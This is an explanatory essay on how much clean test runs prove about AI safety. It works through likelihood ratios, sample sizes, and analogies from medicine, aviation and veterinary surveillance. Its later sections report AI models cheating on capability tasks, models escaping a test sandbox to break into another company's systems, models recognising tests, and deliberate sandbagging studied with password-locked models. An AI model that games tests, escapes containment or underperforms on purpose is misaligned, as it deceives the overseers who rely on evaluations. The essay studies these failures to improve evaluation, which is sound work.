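A bound tells a developer which failure rates are implausibly high. To decide whether to release a model, the developer needs the probability that the model is unsafe, and that requires comparing two possible rates. The calculation is the same as for a negative blood test. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an unsafe model would pass, divided by the chance that an acceptable one would:

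likelihood ratio = (1 − unsafe rate)ⁿ ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)ⁿ

Kaur applies this formula to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from the research group at APIsec, a security company, but its mathematics is simple enough that anyone can check the results.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass it without a failure 59% of the time. If an acceptable model fails half as often, it would pass 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.77, and someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should lower that probability only to 44%. The developer could still truthfully announce, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57%, but this would be almost irrelevant because that bound is nearly six times the 0.1% rate that worries people.

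The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the unsafe model is only 0.07 times as likely to pass all 520, so a run without a failure lowers the probability that the tested model is unsafe from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

A regulator with a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, and Kaur calculates how many clean prompts that takes:

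| Failure rate of the suspected unsafe model | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for the top row and far too few for the other two. The table's figures assume that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If we instead assume that an acceptable model never fails, about half as many prompts are enough (459 for the top row and about 46,000 for the bottom one), because it is easier to distinguish a small failure rate from zero than from a rate half as large.

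Kaur finds that, in a test of 520 prompts, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than 520 refusals only if an unsafe model's failure rate is below about 1 in 750. At a rate of 1%, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a run with no failures would be very surprising. Even a single failure would favour the safer hypothesis, because an unsafe model would typically produce more.

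These calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A run without failures on one kind of prompt sets no upper limit on failures with a different kind unless someone can show that the two are related. However, the queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers would write.

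### Whether a clean run bears on capability at all

Kaur makes a stronger claim about whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, rather than how often it does. Kaur argues that if the output is rare, a capable model would nearly always pass too, so a clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on this question however many prompts it contains. If so, no amount of clean testing would be evidence that a model cannot produce the output.

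The claim is true for short tests and false for long ones. An incapable model always passes. A capable model that produces the output at a rate *p* passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so this is also the likelihood ratio. It stays near 1 only while *n* × *p*, the number of failures to expect from a capable model, is small. For a capable model that would produce the output once in 1,000 prompts:

| Clean prompts | Expected failures if capable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capability, from 50% |
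|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 49.8% |
| 520 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | Less than 0.01% |

The ratio in the second row is Kaur's figure of 59% for AdvBench. It is well below 1, and the paper's estimates for larger benchmarks are lower.

The claim does hold in a narrower case, where the model would produce the output only in response to a technique the testers never tried. Its failure rate in their test would then be zero, so even a million prompts without a failure would leave the likelihood ratio at 1. The testers would need better methods to find the failure.

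Kaur illustrates how much a good method can achieve with an invented team of experts who can get a harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11. Matching that would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000. But suppose the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models. One failed attempt would then have a ratio of only 0.67, and five of them would be slightly weaker evidence than a single failure by the original team. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failure reassuring. (To measure that success rate, the team needs a model known to have the capability.)

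### Deciding the size of the test in advance

A developer can work out before testing whether any result could support the claim it hopes to make. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a formal hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses the highest acceptable success rate on the dangerous task and assumes the model exceeds it unless the results show otherwise.

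If the limit is 1%, the evaluator needs at least 299 trials. A run of 100 trials without a failure rules out only rates above about 3%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small for the limits that the accompanying policy claims implied. The models may still have lacked the capabilities, but the tests were too weak to show it.

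A good model can also easily fail the smallest possible test. A model that succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 trials on average is well under the 1% limit, but it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test. A test of 628 trials that allows up to two successes gives the same protection against an unsafe model, and the 1-in-1,000 model would pass it 97% of the time.

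Evaluators can often stop sooner by checking the evidence after every trial. Abraham Wald developed this method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with at most about a 5% chance of either mistake. She starts a running ratio at 1. Each trial without a success multiplies it by 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. She clears the model if the ratio falls below 1/19 and fails it if the ratio rises above 19.

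If the model never succeeds, she can clear it after 326 trials. One success delays clearance by about 255 trials, and if two occur within the first 185, she stops the test and rules against the model. For a model whose true rate is 0.1%, the procedure averages roughly 420 trials, a third fewer than the fixed test of 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

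A run of tests without a failure can rule out a given failure rate only if the evaluator sets the stopping rule beforehand. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing 300 prompts without a failure. If its developer can keep drawing new sets of 300 and publish the best result, the chance of getting at least one clean set in ten attempts is about 40%.

Testing for many capabilities creates a similar problem. If a model is right at the limit on 20 separate capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. Each test can then have only a 0.25% chance of wrongly clearing the model, which raises the number of clean trials it needs from 299 to 597. This is a fairly small increase for covering 20 capabilities,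 because the number of trials grows only logarithmically as the allowed error rate shrinks.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes many more trials than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% in the old model to 0.5% in the new one. None of the eight benchmarks has that many. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to show that a new model's failure rate is below 1% but too small to show that it fails less often than the old model.

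### Failures too rare to test for

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that their death rate was no higher, by the zero-failure bound, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

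The figure of 275 million miles is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough evidence that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry groups for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock calculated that figure from the exact formula.

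Standards for aircraft are stricter still. Critical systems on airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but few budgets allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

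Even if engineers fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward, showing that a program meets the aircraft standard can take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which removing bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. On the trend they fitted, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause any. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

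Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should expect an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 before its first failure. To expect an even chance of another billion hours without a failure, that person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without one. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then claims that it will probably run for a million without failing must have believed that almost as strongly before the test.

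A good track record can support such a belief, but only weakly. If a company has built ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about its methods, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success. That leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short, which is far too high when people want to be nearly certain. Mathematical proofs that a program matches its specification can help more, though a proof may contain mistakes, and the specification may not match the real world.

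Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle. This makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking software would notice a wrong answer. If there is a 1% chance that the software can't recognise the failure in question, even a billion clean trials can't reduce the doubt below 1% of its starting level. AI developers who use one model to grade another's answers have the same problem.

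Littlewood and Strigini don't rule out using such systems. They want the people responsible to admit that their confidence is limited, rather than claim more than the tests can prove, and then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

### Trials that fail together

The zero-failure bound assumes that trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing a few words. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest, so ten such prompts are less informative than ten unrelated ones.

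Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For a clean run on 520 prompts:

| Prompts per template | Correlation | Effective sample size | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0 | 520 | 0.6% |
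| 10 | 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 153 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 52 | 5.6% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between failures nearly doubles the bound with ten prompts per template and more than triples it with 25. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. An evaluator can't estimate this correlation from a run with no failures, so she has to take it from other models or assume a value.

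Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts that led to a harmful response. Readers therefore can't work out what share of responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

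When an expert attacks a model, her whole attempt counts as a single trial. She may send a hundred messages, but she chooses each one based on the last, and if her basic approach is wrong, all hundred will probably fail. To get a second trial, the evaluator needs someone else to start from scratch without seeing her notes.

### Two tests that miss the same cases

A second negative test adds reassurance only if the second test can find cases that the first one misses. Suppose one test finds 80% of cases and another finds 70%. If their misses are independent, the second test misses 30% of the 20% that the first one missed, or 6% of all cases, so together they find 94%. But if the second test misses every case that the first one missed, together they find only 80%, and the second negative result adds no reassurance.

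The figure that matters is how many of the cases missed by the 80% test the other one also misses. For a condition with a base rate of 10%, and assuming no false alarms, the results are:

| Share of the 80% test's misses that the 70% test also misses | Combined sensitivity | Residual risk after two negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 94% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 85% | 1.6% |
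| 100% | 80% | 2.2% |

To find out which row applies, a doctor needs results from people known to have the condition who took both tests. The separate sensitivities of 80% and 70% aren't enough.

Tests developed separately still tend to miss some of the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. To protect against bugs, some software engineers commissioned two or more versions of a program from separate teams, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes and also found the same inputs difficult.

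Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. But suppose all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program independently has a 10% chance of failing. Each still fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but they fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Butler and Finelli argue that the engineers can't show by experiment that their programs fail independently at the levels of reliability that aircraft need. Joint failures would be so rare that observing them would take as long as testing the whole system, and the engineers assumed independence to avoid that test. Measuring the overlap is feasible for less extreme requirements. Showing that the two programs fail together less than once in a million inputs would take about three million trials without a joint failure,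 which a fast computer may manage.

### Showing that a country is free of a disease

Vets have a well-developed method for combining negative results. A country that exports cattle may have to show that it is free of a disease even though it can't test every animal and its tests aren't perfect. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024) describes the standard approach.

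The vets begin by choosing a "design prevalence", the lowest share of infected herds that they would expect if the disease were present at all. Suppose they choose 1%, and their test detects 90% of infected herds. Each randomly chosen herd then has a 0.9% chance of revealing the disease, and the chance that at least one of 300 herds does so is

1 − (1 − 0.009)³⁰⁰ = 93%

This is the sensitivity of the whole survey. Vets usually set the survey's specificity at 100% because they investigate every positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out as a false positive.

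A country also has evidence from other sources, such as slaughterhouse inspections and farmers' reports of sick animals. This evidence doesn't come from random samples, so officials used to assess it by judgment alone. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a way to quantify it. Each source gets a "scenario tree" that follows an animal or herd through every step needed for detection. An infected cow might have to be old enough to show symptoms, belong to a farmer who calls a vet, and then test positive. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding up the branches that end in detection gives the source's sensitivity.

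If slaughterhouse inspections would reveal the disease half the time and are independent of the survey, the two together would miss it 3.3% of the time. If neither found it, officials who started with even odds that the country was infected could be 96.8% sure that it was free. Martin and colleagues' method also corrects for sources that aren't independent, as when the same farms avoid the survey and send few animals to slaughter.

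The vets can use this year's result as the starting point for next year's, after allowing for the chance that someone has brought the disease in. If that chance is 2% a year, confidence that the disease is absent drops from 96.8% to 94.9% before the next round of testing. A second year without a positive test then raises it to 99.8%.

Testing the herds most likely to be infected can be more useful than testing a larger number. If vets can identify herds with twice the average risk, such as those near an infected neighbour, 300 tests on those herds have a 99.6% chance of finding the disease, compared with 93% for herds chosen at random. This depends on the vets being right about which herds are at higher risk. According to the review, a disease-free country has no infected herds in which to measure the test's sensitivity or study the pattern of infection, so the vets must rely on expert opinion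 or data from elsewhere.

The design prevalence is easier to justify for a contagious disease than for an AI failure. An infection that has been in a country for a few years will usually have spread, so it makes sense to assume that at least 1% of herds would have it. A fault in an AI model doesn't spread, and it could affect only one prompt in a million for as long as people use the model. An evaluator who assumes a minimum failure rate of 1% without a comparable reason is ruling out, by assumption, the rarer failures that make up most of the danger.

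### How many empty surveys are enough

People who clear invasive weeds have to decide when to stop looking. A survey can overlook a few plants, and seeds may survive in the soil for years. Managers have often declared success once they were 95% or 99% sure the weed was gone. In *Optimal eradication* (2006), Regan, McCarthy and colleagues called such thresholds arbitrary. They proposed stopping after the number of surveys without a find that minimises the total expected cost, including the damage if the weed is still there and escapes.

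A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some plants remain, and each survey has a 60% chance of finding them if they do. Another survey is worthwhile if

probability that the weed remains × 0.60 × damage avoided by finding it > cost of the survey

Each empty survey lowers the probability on the left, so at some point it is cheaper to stop:

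| Damage avoided, relative to the cost of one survey | Empty surveys before stopping | Chance that the weed remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 14% |
| 100 times | 5 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 7 | 0.2% |

A manager who always waited until she was 95% sure would do four surveys in every case, although two would be enough for a minor weed and a very destructive one would need seven. How sure she needs to be depends on the cost ratio, much as it did for the woman deciding on a scan, but here it also depends on how likely the next survey is to find anything. If surveys found the weed only 5% of the time, another one might not be worth paying for even if the weed was probably still there. The manager should then stop surveying, but she would have no grounds for declaring the weed gone.

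Managers seldom know how likely a survey is to find the last few plants or how long the seeds survive. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* keeps the same approach to costs but estimates whether the weed is still present from the pattern of past sightings. Suppose surveyors recorded a weed eight times in ten years and then not at all for five. If it were still there and just as easy to find, the chance that all eight sightings would fall in the first ten of the 15 years would be (10/15)⁸, or about 4%. With only two sightings, the chance would be about 44%, so five years without a sighting would be much weaker evidence that the weed was gone. The calculation assumes that the surveyors kept looking as hard as before. If they cut back after the last sighting, or if the few surviving plants are harder to spot than the original infestation, the weed is more likely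 to be there than these figures suggest.

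## How often AI capability evaluations miss what a model can do

An AI model that fails every task in a capability evaluation may still be able to cause the harm that worries its developer. Too few trials is one possible reason, but even a very large evaluation can miss a capability if something is wrong with the tasks or with how the testers run them. To get from "the model failed the tasks" to "the model can't cause the harm", a developer needs four premises:

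1. A model that could cause the harm would succeed at the tasks.
2. The testers brought out the model's best performance.
3. The testers scored its attempts correctly.
4. The model performed in the test as it would in real use.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the four premises holds for 90% of capable models, independently of the others. The evaluation then detects 0.9⁴, or 66%, of capable models and misses 34%. If its specificity is 95%, a negative result lowers a 10% risk to 3.9%. A developer who considered only scoring errors and assumed a miss rate of 10% would calculate a remaining risk of 1.2%, less than a third of the correct figure.

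### Tasks that don't match the threat

Most biology evaluations use answers or written plans, because these are easy to collect and safe to grade. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. CSIS also describes a trial in a real laboratory, where AI help made no significant difference to how many novices completed the work. Using the written test to predict laboratory success would therefore have overestimated the danger.

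An evaluation can also miss a danger if its tasks don't match the threat. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release, and testing more requests in plain English would not have revealed it.

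Song and colleagues conclude that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". A negative result lowers the probability that a model has a capability more when the test tasks closely resemble what an attacker would do.

### What the trial with 153 novices excludes

The laboratory trial resembled the threat much more closely than any written test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in summer 2025. Without human guidance, they attempted tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

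The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so these filters can't explain the result. The judges didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On these figures alone, AI could have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

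The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

If these chances are the trial's sensitivity and its false alarm rate is the usual 5%, its negative likelihood ratio is 0.67 (0.64 ÷ 0.95) for a doubling and 0.28 (0.27 ÷ 0.95) for a tripling. Someone who started with even odds between a doubling and no effect should still give the doubling a 40% chance after the trial. With the same starting odds for a tripling, the chance should fall to 22%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a tripling than the negative result alone, because the group with AI did slightly worse.

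After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five of the trial's tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. A model chosen after the fact deserves less trust than a planned analysis, but other results also suggest that AI helped. The AI group had a higher completion rate for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner.

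So the trial makes it unlikely that the AI models of mid-2025 multiplied a novice's chance of success by more than about 2.6, but it doesn't exclude a smaller benefit that might still matter. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a factor of 2.6 would raise this to 17%, which would not reassure someone with a high cost ratio.

The result also applies only to novices. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI may help them more. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, but many got less out of the models than they could have, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Newer models and better tools could help more, and the researchers warn against treating the trial as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". On the other hand, the researchers gave everyone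 an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

### How much a larger budget reveals

Testers have to give a model a fair chance at a task before concluding that it can't do it. A model works on a long task by writing out its reasoning, running commands and reading the results. This uses tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and testers usually cap how many a model can use to control costs. A model that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was about to succeed.

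The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how many successes evaluations miss when they cap a model's token budget. For AISI's March 2026 paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular ran recent models on hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

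AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the attempts are independent, there is a 60% chance that all ten attempts fail at the smaller budget, but only a 3% chance at the larger one. An average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, which isn't much for a single task, but the total adds up because a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

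AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have given a negative result for every model, including those that could complete the attack with a larger budget. In an earlier comparison of seven models on two such simulations, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Raising the budget required no particular technical skill, so an unskilled attacker with enough money could do it too.

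To see whether budgets matter as much outside hacking, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five other benchmarks. They let each model make five separate runs at each task under each of two conditions. In one, the model learned whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other it didn't. The table shows the average gain from the largest budget that testers commonly use to a still larger one, with the two conditions combined:

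| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

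The mathematics figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to less than one and a half problems. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect an already large starting budget. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The size of an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test shows and what better methods bring out, therefore depends on how poor the original test was.

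On HealthBench, by contrast, making a tiny token budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A low token cap is therefore a particularly serious flaw in a hacking test. It may matter less in a test of written advice, though a different method could still reveal more capability. Letting models submit several answers raised HealthBench scores by about 14 points.

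That gain should be treated with some caution because McFadyen and colleagues scored each model on its best answer. When they counted only the first or last answer from models that had no feedback, scores on most benchmarks fell. A hacker can see which of ten attacks worked, but a novice with ten pieces of medical advice may not know which is correct. How to count repeated answers therefore depends on whether the user could pick out the right one.

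Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a cap that made little difference two years ago can now cause a test to miss much of what a model can do. AISI measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. On hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, the best models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer's threshold were an eight-hour task, the same model would test negative at the smaller budget and positive at the larger one.

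AISI acknowledged in May 2026 that its cap of 2.5 million tokens "understates what models can do". It kept the cap because, without one, models solved so many of its tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The cap is sensible for comparing models but poorly suited to showing that a model lacks an ability.

Testers can also give a model better instructions, access to software, or a program that organises its work into steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (AISI, July 2025) cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have. That research predates the current models, so the figure may no longer apply, but testers still cannot know that they have found the best method. OpenAI's safety framework therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling",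 as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up unless it describes the elicitation used. Kaur makes the same point about failure rates, which depend on the testers' procedure and scoring rule as well as on the model. A report that a model "cannot" do something is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

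### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when a model has had every chance to succeed, evaluators still have to decide which attempts count as successes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also uses a time horizon, but defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time.

Sol often cheated. METR (2026) uses this word when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or adopts methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

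| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If a safety threshold were one week of work, METR's usual rule would give a negative result, and either of the other two rules would give a positive one. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

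When Sol cheated on a task, METR didn't learn whether it could have done the task honestly, which is what a safety evaluator most wants to know. None of the three rules solves this problem. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't, which can produce a false negative, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

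Cheating can also be evidence of the ability testers are looking for. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. Marking those attempts as failures because the models broke the rules would have produced a negative result for models that had carried out a real attack.

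METR considered none of its three figures for Sol robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR was relying mainly on the base rate, which was reasonable because the test result was so vague. But its conclusion is only as reliable as the trend and the other scores, which came from OpenAI.

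### Models that recognise a test

A capability evaluation also relies on the model performing as well in the test as it would elsewhere. This is less certain if the model can tell it is being tested, and current models often can. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model in the study outperformed its older ones, and companies have released stronger models since.

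The wording of the question affects these figures. A question that works well for one model can give results little better than chance for another, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. They also found that every model, regardless of which company built it, judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use. A study that drew its real conversations mostly from one company's model could therefore rank the others wrongly.

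Models can recognise a test when asked, and they also think about being tested unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. This probably understates how often models recognise a test, because they can do so without mentioning it. METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

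Recognising a test doesn't necessarily distort its result. A student who knows she is sitting an exam usually tries harder. According to Li and colleagues, a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, take a simulated harm less seriously, exploit the test to get a higher score, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Of these, only sandbagging would produce a false negative in a test of ability. Much of the evidence on test awareness concerns how models behave rather than how well they perform, so it casts more doubt on evaluations of honesty than on evaluations of skill.

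If a model did hold back, however, its testers might not notice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from others.

### Measuring the miss rate with a positive control

Nobody knows how often the four premises fail together, because the false-negative rate of most dangerous-capability evaluations is unknown. A medical laboratory measures its rate by testing samples from patients known to have the disease, but an AI developer usually has no models known to have the capability being tested. If a developer releases a model after a false negative, it may learn of the mistake only if someone uses the model to cause harm. A long period without harm may simply mean that nobody skilled has tried.

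Researchers could estimate how often an evaluation misses a capability by using positive controls, which are models they have built or chosen because they know the models have that capability. They would give these models to evaluators who don't know this and count how often the evaluation detects the capability. If it does so in 14 of 20 models, the estimated false-negative rate is 30%. Including some models without the capability would let the researchers measure specificity as well.

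Researchers can test elicitation methods on a model whose ability they have locked behind a password. They train the model to do a task well only when the prompt contains the password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They can confirm the ability by supplying the password, then see whether an elicitation method brings it out without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used this approach and described its main weakness, which is that training a model to hide a skill may not produce the same kind of hiding that occurs by accident. The result also depends on both how well the researchers locked the model and how good the elicitation method is.

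Taylor and colleagues compared elicitation methods on locked models, each of which had to do at least 10 percentage points better on some task when given the password. Clever prompting did not reliably recover the hidden performance. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, recovered it fully in every locked model after a single correct demonstration of the task. Fine-tuning sometimes improved the ordinary models too, which made the locked ones harder to identify but suggests that the original tests had understated what some ordinary models could do.

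The remedy needs only a single demonstration, but it must be a correct answer to the task testers care about. Demonstrations of other tasks did not work. An expert can write the answer for a test of known laboratory methods, but supplying one would be much harder for the novel weapons that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without having been locked.

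The study can't provide a general miss rate because it used only ten models, some of them ordinary, and one team of auditors. Even if an evaluation had found the capability in ten out of ten known cases, the zero-failure bound would still allow a miss rate of up to 26%.

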